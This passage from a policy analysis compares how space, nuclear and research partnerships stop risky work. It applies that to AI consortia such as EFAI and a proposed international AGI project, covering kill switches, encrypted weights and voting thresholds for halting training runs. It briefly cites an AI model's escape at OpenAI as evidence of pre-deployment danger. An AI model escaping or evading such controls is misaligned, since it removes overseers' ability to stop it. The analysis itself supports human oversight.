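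NASA scores each risk from one to five for both likelihood and impact. After meetings with Roscosmos in May and June 2024, it raised the leak to five on both scales. Yet officials from both agencies told the inspector general that the leak was not an immediate risk to the station's structure. Perhaps the score reflected how the leak might worsen, while the officials were describing the station's condition that summer.

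Roscosmos was confident that it could close the hatch before the leak became "untenable". The NASA Office of Inspector General found that the two agencies had never agreed on what leak rate would be untenable. Both could therefore agree to close the hatch in time but have very different moments in mind.

### Neither side could prove its case

A joint commission of American and Russian advisers met in Moscow in September 2024 and failed to agree on the cause or danger of the station's leaks. Bob Cabana, a former astronaut who leads the American side, explained the disagreement that November, as SpacePolicyOnline.com reported in *U.S., Russia Disagree on Causes, Risks of Leaks on ISS*.

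The Russian engineers blamed metal fatigue from tiny, constant vibrations. NASA suspected a combination of causes, including air pressure, mechanical stress, stresses left in the metal, the properties of the material and its surroundings. The Russians did not think the tunnel could realistically disintegrate, but NASA worried about what Cabana called "the possibility of a catastrophic failure" (quoted in CNN, 2024).

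Cabana said the Russians could not convince NASA that the station was safe, and NASA could not convince them that it was unsafe. The partners had never settled who carried the burden of proof, so the station kept operating by default. At ITER, the operator had to prove safety, so similar uncertainty was enough to block assembly.

The commission recommended bringing in independent experts from universities or industry. "Good engineers should be able to reach a solution and agree on it," Cabana said. NASA had appointed some by November 2024 and was waiting for Russia to do the same. In April 2025 the agencies still disagreed about the cause and the risk, and a member of NASA's safety panel called the leak "one of our highest concerns", according to Aviation Week's *Space Ops*.

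The commission met again in Houston in March 2026. Specialists had narrowed the search for the cause to two candidates, according to *Eliminating air leaks did not remove the problem of cracks*, published on the website of Ukraine's national space centre, and the two sides agreed on further tests. Better evidence had brought the engineers closer to agreement on the cause, but more than six years after the first leak, the two sides still disagreed about how serious the cracks were and how much risk to accept.

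NASA had passed up an obvious hold point in late 2021. That November, its inspector general recommended identifying and reducing the risks from the cracks before agreeing to extend the station's life. NASA only partially accepted the recommendation, and the Biden administration announced an extension to 2030 at the end of the year. The leak rate peaked a little over two years later.

### Closing the hatches

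While the engineers argued, the two agencies agreed on precautions. Russia keeps the tunnel shut unless cosmonauts need to load or unload a Progress. Whenever they open it, the crew closes a hatch between the Russian and American segments, with crew members on each side. "It's not a comfortable thing," said Mike Barratt, an American astronaut who had lived with the arrangement, but he called it the best agreement the specialists on both sides could reach.

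Each agency could accept these measures without giving up its own explanation. Limiting how often the tunnel was pressurised also reduced the strain on the metal, a sensible precaution under either explanation.

Closing the tunnel permanently would have been safer, but much of the burden would have fallen on Russia. The station would have lost one of its four Russian docking ports, out of eight in total, and needed extra propellant to hold its altitude and orientation. It could still have functioned, so the choice involved expense and convenience as well as safety.

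The leak had only a modest effect on crewed flights. In June 2025 NASA postponed Axiom-4, a private astronaut mission, apparently to check whether recent repairs had worked, but the mission launched later that month. In July NASA reported that the leaks had stabilised and went ahead with its next regular crew, according to SpacePolicyOnline.com's *NASA Says ISS Air Leaks Have Stabilized as Crew-11 Prepares for Launch*. The agencies had kept launching people over the years because they did not consider the leak an imminent threat.

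### Two hours in June 2026

In March 2026 NASA told Congress that the leaks had stopped. In early June Roscosmos noticed that air was escaping at two pounds a day and found new possible leak sites. It decided on a more extensive repair, which involved cutting a bracket to reach a suspected crack. NASA thought this could increase the risk to the surrounding structure.

SpacePolicyOnline.com's *Five ISS Crew Members Temporarily Take Shelter Due to Russian Segment Air Leak* gives the sequence for Friday 5 June, in US Eastern time:

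1. At 9.03 am NASA's mission control told five of the seven crew members to take shelter in a docked Crew Dragon spacecraft, ready to leave.
2. At 9.16 am a NASA spokeswoman announced the order publicly.
3. Two cosmonauts stayed in the station to carry out the repair. They would have escaped in the Soyuz at the other end.
4. About two hours after the order, Roscosmos paused the repair to take more measurements, and the five returned to work.

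The five included a Russian, Andrey Fedyaev, who had arrived on the Dragon, and an American, Chris Williams, who had arrived on the Soyuz. Dragon normally carries four people, but after the Soyuz accident the partners had approved carrying a fifth in an emergency, who would have no helmet or connection to life support.

Roscosmos said there was no immediate threat to the crew, according to South China Morning Post's *Astronauts take shelter as air leaks worsen on International Space Station* (2026). NASA was able to move people to safety without first persuading Roscosmos or identifying the cause of the cracks. The staff on duty in an AI consortium could have a similar power to isolate a model before the partners agree on whether it is dangerous.

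The order moved the crew but did not prohibit the repair. NASA might have claimed authority to prohibit it under the memorandum's emergency clause, although a planned repair is not obviously an emergency and the cosmonauts were working on Russian hardware. Gizmodo, citing Ars Technica, reports that the evacuation order prompted Russia to back down. NASA credits Roscosmos with the decision and says only that NASA "strongly supported" it. The timing fits both versions. With five of the seven crew members waiting in an escape vehicle, Roscosmos would have found it harder to treat the repair as routine.

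The dispute continued until Russia told NASA that it would take the tunnel out of service, Gizmodo reported. In August, NASA confirmed that the sealing work had stopped the module's air leak, according to the Russian technology site iXBT.com. It is unclear whether the sealing replaced the plan to close the tunnel or was part of it. NASA's announcement in March had remained true for only about ten weeks, so a longer period without leaks would be better evidence that the repair has worked.

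### Russia announces that it will leave, and stays

A partner that considers the station too dangerous can withdraw. *Article 28 Withdrawal*, in the Japanese space agency JAXA's online text of the 1998 agreement, requires "at least one year's prior written notice". Before the year is up, the partners "shall endeavor to reach agreement" on the terms, which obliges them only to try. If Canada leaves, it must also ensure that the United States can keep using the Canadian equipment, including the robotic arm, because the agreement calls Canada's contribution "an essential part of the Space Station". The article places no matching duty on Russia, whose engines are at least as important.

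In July 2022 the new head of Roscosmos, Yuri Borisov, told President Putin that Russia would leave the station after 2024. The statement gave no exact date and was not the written notice that Article 28 requires. Russia did not leave, and later committed to staying until 2028.

One reason is physical. The American and Russian segments depend on each other:

- **Propulsion:** NASA relies on Russian engines and Progress spacecraft to keep the station at the right altitude and orientation.
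- **Power:** American solar arrays are the station's main source of electricity. The 1998 plan also included a 19-kilowatt Russian power platform, but Russia never launched it.
- **Crew:** at least one person from each agency has to be on board to operate the station. American and Russian spacecraft therefore carry members of each other's crews, so that both agencies still have someone aboard if one type of spacecraft is grounded.

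Russia also had no other station to move to. It had planned its own station in a polar orbit, built around a module originally designed as a power plant and laboratory. Scientific American's *Russia Quietly Changed Its Space Station Plans. Here’s What That Means* reports that the module lacked basics such as a toilet and a main computer, and was supposed to launch on a rocket variant that had never flown. The analyst Pavel Luzin thought the module "impossible to redesign into the core of a future station".

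The United States would also have been in trouble if Russia had given a year's notice, because a year is far too short to design and launch a replacement for the Russian propulsion. The contract for an American spacecraft to bring the station down allows about five and a half years. The inspector general considered even that unrealistic, since NASA's major spaceflight projects have taken about eight and a half years on average. The station's hardware therefore makes leaving very hard, even though its treaty makes leaving easy, unlike ITER's, which makes it expensive.

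This dependence has probably helped keep the partnership together since 2022. It also means that a partner cannot credibly threaten to leave over a safety problem such as a crack in a tunnel, because it needs the others' engines or electricity.

### Bringing the station down

CERN can switch off its collider and leave it in its tunnel, but the space station gradually loses altitude and would eventually fall to Earth if its partners abandoned it. It weighs about 420 tonnes, and parts of it could land on a populated area. Ending the project safely means steering the station into an empty part of the Pacific Ocean, which takes years of preparation and needs both main partners.

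The original plan for deorbiting the station used three Progress spacecraft, but NASA and its partners later concluded that these would not give enough control. In June 2024 NASA awarded SpaceX an $843 million contract for a purpose-built deorbit vehicle, not including its launch. Under that summer's plan, the partners would let the station's orbit sink naturally, starting between 2026 and 2028. The American vehicle would launch in 2029, and two Progress spacecraft would help control the station until the American vehicle pushed it into the atmosphere in 2031.

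Russia had not committed to this plan. Its promise to operate the station ends in 2028, before the American vehicle is due to arrive, so the inspector general found it unclear whether a controlled descent would be possible. That date had not changed by June 2026, though NASA expected Russia to extend its commitment to 2030 later, according to SpacePolicyOnline.com's *ASAP Worries About ISS, GAO Wonders What Comes Next*.

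The partners also needed a plan for bringing the station down early, for example after a collision. The plan they agreed on in December 2016 did not assign responsibility for carrying it out, and a September 2023 revision still left open who would supply the propellant and who would pay. Mission control could order five people into a spacecraft with one radio call, but NASA had no authority to impose an answer to these questions. The two agencies signed an agreement on their roles only in July 2024, more than seven years after the first plan.

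NASA faces a choice much like the one it had in 2021. GAO's *The Next Outpost* (2026) says the agency must decide by the middle of 2027 whether to extend the station's life again or replace it with a commercial one. A bill in the Senate would keep the station running until at least 2032. GAO separately estimated that if the commercial stations take as long as NASA's major projects usually do, they will probably not be ready until 2031. Susan Helms, a former astronaut who chairs NASA's safety panel, warned in June 2026 that the margin for managing the station's risks had shrunk "to an alarming level". An extension would need Russia's agreement, and the partners may have to decide on it before they agree on how dangerous the cracks are.

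## Public AI consortia: who could stop a training run under the rules proposed so far

On 2 December 2026 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission, the EU's executive. The seven states are still settling the rules for a joint AI laboratory, whereas the space station's partners are disputing a cracked tunnel under rules they agreed in 1998.

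EFAI will be a non-profit laboratory for research that is too long-term for venture capital and needs too much computing for universities. The first phase has more than €1 billion, according to *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), a press release from the French president's office. Private partners, including the German company Schwarz Digits and the American chipmaker AMD, have promised an initial €800 million over five years. The participating states plan to provide 100 million hours a year on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train most AI models. Work is expected to begin in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

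That is enough computing to make stopping a training run a practical question. A hundred million GPU hours a year keeps about 11,400 chips running day and night. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a realistic figure for Nvidia's H100, the year's total is about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. EFAI could pass that threshold with about 7 per cent of one year's allocation.

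The plans also include AI agents, which act on their own, and reinforcement learning among the early research priorities, according to *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

### What the legal form settles

The founders intend to register EFAI as a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal form for digital projects that at least three EU member states run together. The European Parliament and Council's *Decision (EU) 2022/2481* (2022) sets the minimum rules:

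- **Members:** a state must contribute money or something else of value to join and vote. Other states may watch as observers. Companies and some non-EU countries may also become members if the statutes allow it.
- **Votes:** the member states must jointly hold a majority, however much the other members pay.
- **Assembly:** this body of all the members has full decision-making powers, including over the budget, and appoints a director to run the consortium.
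- **Commission:** it attends the assembly without a vote. If a centrally managed EU programme helps to pay for the project, the Commission may veto decisions that relate only to actions financed that way.

A joint majority lets the states outvote the companies only when the states agree. Suppose EFAI's statutes gave the seven states and six private partners one vote each. If five states wanted to halt a run and the other two sided with the companies, the run would continue by eight votes to five. The statutes could prevent this by reserving safety decisions for the states.

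The Commission's veto is a weak safeguard against a dangerous run. The Commission could block a decision to start a run with EU money, but once the assembly had approved a run lasting several months, there would be no further decision to veto. The veto might even keep a run going against the assembly's wishes, because a vote to halt an EU-financed run is also a decision about an EU-financed action, which the Commission could block.

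The director, as the executive, could presumably order a halt without waiting for the assembly. However, the Decision does not require the statutes to give the director that power or to include any emergency stop. The statutes must cover voting rights, members' duties, the ownership of assets, liability and the procedure for winding up, but any other rules on stopping are left to the founders. The European Commission presents this freedom to tailor voting and governing bodies as an advantage of an EDIC.

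### Writing the rules before the first run

EFAI does not appear to have published any statutes. The European Commission's *Progress report on multi-country projects* (June 2026) listed five existing EDICs, none of them a frontier AI laboratory. The closest, an alliance for language technologies with 17 member states, takes part in a project to develop open large language models.

A recent precedent suggests that the founders have a few months. France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands applied for an EDIC for shared open-source software and other digital commons on 8 July 2025. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2170* (2025) set it up on 29 October, less than four months later. The European Commission has promised to fast-track EFAI's approval, so an application early in 2027 could fit the planned start.

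The most important clauses may never appear in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. The Commission has to publish only the parts of an EDIC's statutes that cover its name and seat, duration and winding up, liability and tax status. Under the published text for the digital commons EDIC, the assembly decides on winding up "in accordance with Article 13", but Article 13 is not included. An EDIC must publish its assembly's decisions within 15 days. Unless EFAI chose to publish its full statutes, outsiders could therefore learn that its members had voted to continue a training run, but not what majority would have been needed to halt it.

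If the statutes of a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC) lack an emergency stop, adding one could be slow. The EDIC has ten days to send most amendments to the European Commission, which then has 60 days to object. The amendment takes effect only when that period ends or the Commission waives it. A consortium that noticed the omission during a training run could wait up to 70 days after voting for the amendment, which is longer than many runs last.

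The Commission could refuse to set up an EDIC whose application failed the Decision's requirements, but those requirements do not include an emergency stop. Tar (2026), in *EU digital policy targets set for overhaul to embrace competitiveness, security*, reported that the wider programme containing these rules could be revised in 2027. Lawmakers could then require any EDIC that trains large models to have a stopping rule. EFAI may have started work by then, so its founders would do better to write one themselves.

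### How a halted project could carry on elsewhere

Closing the consortium might not end the research. The Decision allows an EDIC that is winding up to transfer its activities to another legal entity. In the digital commons EDIC, if no successor takes over the assets, the members divide what remains after debts in proportion to what they have paid. If EFAI copied that clause and counted its models as assets, a vote to shut the laboratory because a model was dangerous could leave several governments with copies of that model.

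EFAI's purpose makes this more likely, because its founders want it to produce new companies and work through open science. If the assembly halted a project, the team might continue it in a start-up, and anybody could continue it if the laboratory had published the model's weights. EFAI's statutes must set rules on intellectual property ownership anyway, and those rules could forbid transferring anything from a halted run without the assembly's consent.

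EFAI will probably train on computers in several countries, and a government could also stop a run that depended on the machines it lends by withdrawing them, if its agreement with EFAI allowed that. A run that could move to other machines would only slow down.

Limited liability weakens the members' financial reason to stop a training run. Unless the statutes provide otherwise, each member is liable for the consortium's debts only up to the amount it has contributed. If a model caused great damage and a court awarded compensation, the victims could bear most of the loss.

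### What regulators can do during training

At ITER, France's nuclear regulator could refuse permission before an irreversible step. The AI Act gives no European regulator a comparable hold point. As adopted, it does not apply to researching, testing or developing a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. It also exempts models built and used solely for scientific research, an exemption that could cover much of EFAI's work.

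A company that intends to market a general-purpose model must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that training will pass 10²⁵ operations. If the Commission later finds a serious risk, it can demand safety measures and restrict, withdraw or recall the model. None of these powers expressly allows it to halt training, and a recall is possible only after the model has been built.

The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act goes further, because developers that sign it promise to proceed with development only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable. EFAI could sign it, but would then be judging its own run.

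A court might still intervene. A lawsuit against CERN in Switzerland failed because CERN has immunity, but an EDIC can be a party to legal proceedings. The law of the state where it has its seat determines which courts hear disputes. A claimant would also have to identify a law that the training run had broken, which is currently harder than getting a court to hear the case.

### "Intelsat for AGI"

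EFAI is small compared with the proposals for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence. The philosopher William MacAskill made one such proposal, with specific voting rules, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He describes the note as work in progress and expects many details to be wrong, but it is detailed enough to work out who could stop a training run.

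The project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Voting power would depend on investment. The United States would hold 52 per cent, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that keep to the project's rules. Later investors could buy the remaining 23 per cent, though companies would get no votes.

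A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could usually decide alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). MacAskill's examples of major decisions are what values to train into the models, whether to release their weights and whether to deploy them. The examples don't include stopping a training run, but the list is not meant to be complete.

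The classification matters a great deal:

| How the treaty treats a halt | What a halt needs | Who can keep the run going |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision | More than half of the votes | The United States alone |
| Major decision | Two-thirds of the votes and six founders | The United States alone, or any four founders |
| Continuing is the major decision | Refusal by the United States, or by any four founders | Nobody, once either refuses |
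| Any founder may use a kill switch alone | One founder | Nobody, until the founders restore the power |

Under the first two rules, all the other members together could not stop a run that the United States wanted. Classifying a halt as a "major decision" would make halting harder, because the United States would then need five other founders to agree before it could stop a run it feared.

If a major decision were needed to *continue*, the smaller founders would have real power, but the project might stall over disagreements that had nothing to do with danger. The nine founders together hold 67 per cent of the votes, barely above two-thirds. If the eight smaller ones had equal shares and one voted no, the other founders would have about 65 per cent and would need support from later investors.

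As designed, the project puts its strongest checks on what happens after training. Four founders could block the deployment of a finished model, but they could not stop the project from making it. The draft treaty's definition of "safe" likewise requires extensive tests of "the resulting models" but does not mention the run that produces them. But a model can be dangerous before anyone deploys it, as the escape at OpenAI showed.

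### Nine leaders and a kill switch

The proposal would place half of the project's data centres in the United States and spread the rest among the other founders. Every data centre would have a kill switch that the leaders of every founding member could use. MacAskill intends the switches to guard against an American takeover of the data centres after the project has built AGI, but they could also stop a dangerous training run.

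The main proposal does not specify whether "access" means that any leader may shut down every data centre, that several leaders must act together, or that each leader controls only the machines in their own country. If one leader could shut down every data centre, the voting rules would no longer determine whether a run continued. New Zealand could halt a project in which it held less than 2 per cent of the votes, and could do so again as soon as the others restarted it. This power would protect against a danger that only one member had noticed, but a member could also use it to extract a concession on something else.

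A switch that worked only if several leaders agreed would prevent such abuse, but they might have to reach each other within minutes. The choice also depends on how often each member raises a false alarm, which is calculated in the next section.

The switches' location is also a weakness. Half of them would be in the United States, in facilities that American contractors would probably run. MacAskill suggests hiring one or more existing developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the work. An order like the one that barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models could keep the other founders' inspectors out of the facilities, leaving them unable to check that their switches still worked.

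The proposal also calls for the project to encrypt the model's weights, if technically feasible, and give each founder a part. Decryption would need the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. This would do little to interrupt a run in progress, because computers need usable weights to train. It might work better as a control on restarting, since encryption could lock the saved state of a stopped run. Restarting would then need the agreement of six founders, so any four could block it.

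### How the original Intelsat voted

Intelsat began in 1964 as an international organisation to run communications satellites. Its members voted in proportion to their investment, and Comsat, the company that represented the United States, started with about 61 per cent. The permanent agreement of 1971 weakened the American position. No governor could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes. If the board could not agree unanimously, a substantive decision could pass in either of two ways:

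1. at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes supported it; or
2. all the governors except three supported it, whatever their investment.

Under the second route, the smaller investors could overrule the largest if it had no more than two allies. MacAskill's version omits this route. On a board of his nine founders, it would let any six of the other members halt a run over American objections. It would also apply to proposals to continue a run, unless the treaty restricted it to votes to stop.

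Intelsat's history also supports starting with an interim deal. It launched its first satellite under temporary rules and renegotiated them later. MacAskill's draft likewise calls for permanent arrangements within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. But Intelsat's partners could correct an unfair voting rule after a few years without much harm, whereas an AI consortium might not get the chance to correct interim rules that failed to stop a disastrous training run.

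### Other proposals

The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), proposed in 2023, would have been the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, because its members would have banned all such work elsewhere. As long as the ban held, a halt at MAGIC would have stopped all frontier development, and no competitor could have used the delay to catch up. But the proposal deliberately left aside whether the ban was politically feasible and what rules would enforce it. By 2026 several American and Chinese companies were training frontier models, and a ban would have to stop all of them.

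The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, published a plan for a "CERN for AI" in 2025. It has since advised on the European Frontier AI Initiative, apparently an earlier name for EFAI. CFG's *Frontier AI initiative* cites CERN as a model for mixing researchers from many countries, but recommends "moving away from consensus-based models" of governance because they slowed earlier European ventures.

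The advice against consensus is sound for an emergency stop, since consensus would let one member keep a dangerous run going. CFG treats quick decisions as good in general, but slowness has some value when members are approving a new run, because one member with a serious objection can delay the start until somebody answers it. A laboratory could make runs harder to approve than to stop.

In November 2025, authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that warns of human extinction from superintelligent AI, published a draft treaty. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computing used in training and track AI chips to enforce the cap, but would not create a joint laboratory. A technical body could act quickly, subject to a veto by the members' political representatives.

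Under this arrangement the experts act first, and governments that disagree need the votes to reverse them. This suits a fast-moving danger better than the rules at CERN or ITER, where worried members would have to assemble a majority before a halt. A joint laboratory could adopt the same idea without the rest of the treaty. It should probably let its technical staff stop a training run on these terms but not restart one, since a hasty decision to restart is much harder to correct if it turns out to be wrong.

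### The case against a joint project

The most common complaint is that a consortium would be slow. Forethought concedes that an international project would be more bureaucratic than an American one, and that this could let competitors overtake it or lead it to handle a dangerous system incompetently. EFAI has already had some delay. CFG expected a launch in the first quarter of 2026, but it came at least eight months later. According to CFG, the cost of developing a frontier model grows by a factor of 3.5 each year, so a delay of that length would more than double it.

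A slow council is dangerous mainly when stopping work requires a vote. If work stopped by default after each stage, the council's delays would waste money but would not let a hazard grow. Members would then be under pressure to approve stages quickly, especially when delays were expensive. MacAskill wants the project to fund runs three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, and estimates that by 2030 the largest could cost a trillion dollars.

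More members also mean more people who could leak or steal the weights, which gives a single company or government an advantage in security. MacAskill chose five of the founders partly because they already share intelligence, and CFG warns that EFAI would attract spies. Splitting the encryption among the founders reduces the risk that one of them takes a stored model for itself, but every data centre that runs the model still has to be secure.

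Critics also fear the power a single project would hold. MacAskill acknowledges that it would be more centralised than regulated private companies, could abuse its position and might innovate less. It would put some limits on the US government that a project run by the United States alone would not, but their strength depends on the voting rule. With 52 per cent of the votes, the United States would need other members' support for deployment but, on the most natural reading, not for training.

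If countries outside the project stopped training frontier models, MacAskill would offer them cheap access to its AI, trade, a share of its equity and a promise not to use AI against their sovereignty. Those that refused would lose all AI-related trade. He would encourage China to join, but not as a founder, and admits that a coalition of democracies makes racing or conflict with China more likely than a UN-led project would. If China raced, the project's members would have the same reason to keep a run going that American companies have now. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute addresses this by making China a joint leader, which requires far more trust, or far better verification, between the American and Chinese governments.

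EFAI would have no monopoly, so halting one of its runs would leave every other developer free to continue. A halt would still contain the danger from EFAI's own model, and it might be easier than at a company because, CFG argues, a non-profit laboratory would escape the commercial pressure to "release or perish". The private partners who put up €800 million may be less willing to accept an idle laboratory, particularly if they joined hoping to find start-ups to invest in.

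### When the smaller members have leverage

MacAskill thinks the United States might accept a joint project to share costs, attract foreign talent and secure its supply of chips. Other countries could also press it to accept by threatening to withhold the lithography machines that chipmakers need, to close their markets to American AI or to build a rival project. He considers such threats more plausible if governments come to believe that AI is about to improve explosively, but he thinks they are more likely to see it as another technology like electricity or the internet.

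Most of this leverage works before the data centres are filled with chips. Withholding lithography machines limits how many chips factories can make in future years, but does not affect a run using chips already installed. A country that wants the power to stop a run would have to obtain it as a condition of joining, while the United States still needs its machines, money or researchers.

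## How voting rules change the chance of stopping

The table below compares the cases described so far.

| Case | Who stopped it, or could have | Rule | Default | Length of stop | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Researchers | Voluntary agreement | Wait | About 7 months | Conference voted for safety rules |
| Bird flu, 2012 | Researchers | Voluntary agreement | Resume after 60 days | About a year | Researchers declared it over |
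| Gain-of-function, 2014 | US government, as funder | Executive decision | No new money | About 3 years | Case-by-case review |
| Gain-of-function, 2025 | US president | Executive order | Stay suspended | Over a year so far | About 40 projects on hold in September 2026 |
| Mirror life, 2024 | Researchers and funders | Each decides alone | Do not start | Open-ended | No known project |
| LOHAFEX, 2009 | German research ministry | Funder's decision | Wait | Two weeks | Approved after review |
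| SPICE, 2011 | British research councils | Stage gate | Wait | Permanent | Researchers cancelled the test |
| SCoPEx, 2021 | Swedish launch company | Refusal to fly | No flight | Permanent | Project dropped by 2024 |
| Large Hadron Collider, 2008 | CERN Council could have | No rule on danger | Continue | None | Collider started |
| ITER, 2022 | French regulator | Hold point | Wait | Almost five years so far | Vessel welding still barred |
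| Space station leak, from 2019 | Russia in its modules, NASA in an emergency | Consensus, with exceptions | Continue | Two hours in June 2026 | Repair paused, leak later sealed |
| EFAI, 2026 | Members' assembly | Not yet published | Probably continue | None yet | Work not yet begun |

The decision to stop this work came from researchers, a funder, a regulator, a launch company or one partner's mission control, never from a vote by a council of member states. Defaults also seem to have mattered. The collider and the space station would keep running unless somebody decided to stop them, and neither stopped for long. Work that had to wait for approval usually waited months or years.

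LOHAFEX is an exception, because its ship was already at sea and its Indian partners were pressing for approval. The bird flu pause is another, because the researchers could have resumed after 60 days but chose to wait. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) reports that three of the researchers eventually argued that the conditions for resuming "have been met in some countries". Forty signatories then declared the pause over. The 2014 halt allowed waivers for research that an agency head judged "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security".

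No council in these cases voted on a halt, so we cannot tell from them how one would vote. We can still calculate the effect of different voting rules.

### Two kinds of mistake

*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) analyses committees whose members want the same thing but make mistakes. Each member votes yes or no on a project, and the committee accepts it if at least k of its n members vote yes. Raising k makes the committee accept fewer bad projects, but also fewer good ones.

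Majority rule is best in the special case where members are equally likely to reject a good project or approve a bad one, and a project picked at random would break even on average. The worse the projects on offer, the more votes the committee should require to approve one. A larger committee should also require more votes, although the best number grows more slowly than the membership.

The same mathematics applies to a vote on stopping a training run. The two possible mistakes are missing a real danger and stopping a safe run.

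### Nine members vote on a run

Suppose a consortium has nine members who judge each run independently. Each member recognises a dangerous run with probability 0.7 and raises a false alarm about a safe one with probability 0.1. A run stops if at least k members vote to stop it. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real consortium.

The chance of a correct stop, D(k), is the chance that at least k members recognise a real danger:

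D(k) = sum, for j from k to 9, of C(9, j) × 0.7ʲ × 0.3⁹⁻ʲ

C(9, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of nine. The chance of a needless stop, F(k), has the same form:

F(k) = sum, for j from k to 9, of C(9, j) × 0.1ʲ × 0.9⁹⁻ʲ

When one vote is enough to stop the research, dangerous research continues only if all nine members miss the danger. The chance of that is 0.3⁹, or about 0.00002.

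To compare the rules, suppose that one run in a hundred is dangerous and that missing a danger costs 1,000 times as much as a needless stop. Counting a needless stop as a loss of 1, the expected loss per run is:

L(k) = 0.01 × 1,000 × (1 − D(k)) + 0.99 × F(k)

| Votes needed to stop | Chance of a correct stop | Chance of a needless stop | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99998 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
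| 2 | 0.9996 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.996 | 0.053 | 0.095 |
| 4 | 0.975 | 0.008 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.0009 | 0.99 |
| 7 | 0.46 | 0.000003 | 5.4 |
| 9 | 0.04 | almost zero | 9.6 |

Requiring three votes to stop a run gives the lowest expected loss. Requiring a five-vote majority catches nine dangers in ten, but its expected loss is ten times higher because each miss does so much harm. Under these assumptions, majority rule is hardly better than cancelling every run, which has an expected loss of 0.99.

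Three votes to stop are enough because a vote to stop is stronger evidence than a vote to continue. When the danger is real, a member is seven times as likely to vote to stop (0.7 against 0.1) and a third as likely to vote to continue (0.3 against 0.9). Before the vote, the chance of danger is 1 in 100. After three votes to stop and six to continue, it is about 1 in 210. With only two votes to stop, it is about 1 in 4,400. Stopping is worthwhile when the chance exceeds roughly 1 in 1,000, so two votes are too few.

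The consortium should therefore sometimes stop a run that is very probably safe. Six members who saw no danger may find this hard to accept, which is a good reason to set the number of votes needed to stop a run before anyone knows which run it will affect.

### How the answer depends on the inputs

The cost of a missed danger is the hardest input to estimate, but the best rule changes only when that cost changes a great deal:

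| Cost of a missed danger, compared with a needless stop | Best rule for nine members |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 times | 5 votes |
| 10 to 210 times | 4 votes |
| 210 to 4,400 times | 3 votes |
| 4,400 to 93,000 times | 2 votes |
| 93,000 to 1.9 million times | 1 vote |
| More than that | Cancel the run without a vote |

Members can agree on three votes even if their estimates of how much worse a missed danger is than a needless stop differ by a factor of ten. Someone who thinks a run could cause human extinction may put that ratio beyond the last row of the table, and no voting rule will satisfy that person. The best number of votes also depends on the other inputs. It falls to two if one run in ten is dangerous and a missed danger is still 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop.

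With the original inputs, a consortium should need two votes to stop a run if it has seven members, six if it has eighteen, and seven if it has twenty. In March 2012 the US biosecurity board voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing one of the two bird flu papers in full, according to Epstein. Under the eighteen-member rule, the six opposing votes would have been enough to withhold it. However, the board was only advisory, and publishing a paper has different risks from training a model.

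The wording of the ballot question also matters. The calculation assumes that members report whether they have recognised a danger. Suppose the chair instead asks, "Should we stop?", and each member answers from their own evidence alone. Even a member who has seen nothing wrong should put the chance of danger at about 1 in 300, well above the 1 in 1,000 that justifies stopping. All nine would vote to stop every run, and nobody could tell from the votes what any member had found.

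### What breaks the result

The three-vote rule works well only if members judge independently, report honestly and have equal votes. In the next table, the other inputs stay the same:

| Situation | Expected loss with three votes | Best rule, and its loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nine independent, honest members | 0.095 | 3 votes, 0.095 |
| Six members rely on one shared test report | 2.1 | 1 vote, 0.42 |
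| All nine rely on one shared report | 3.1 | No rule helps, 3.1 |
| Four members always vote to continue | 1.6 | 2 votes, 0.39 |
| Two members always vote to stop | 0.52 | 4 votes, 0.19 |
| One member can veto any halt | 3.0 | 3 votes, 3.0 |

If six of a consortium's nine members rely on the same report, they will either all raise the alarm or all miss the danger. The nine votes then reflect only four independent sources of evidence (the shared report and one for each of the other three members). If stopping the run takes three votes and the report misses the danger, all three of those members must recognise it.

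Members may share evidence without realising it. A consortium would probably use AI models to help check test results, and models from different developers tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge how pairs of statements were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that such a panel is worth is:

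effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × φ)

Here φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always err together. Kohli measured 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, which would be expected less than once if their errors were independent. The best single judge did about as well as the whole panel.

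More judges would not have solved the problem, because at that correlation even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.6 votes. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure of correlation, which they estimated at about 0.6 between openly available models from different families. By their formula, if members each recognise 70 per cent of dangers and their judgements are this correlated, a majority vote will miss about 25 per cent of dangers however many members there are.

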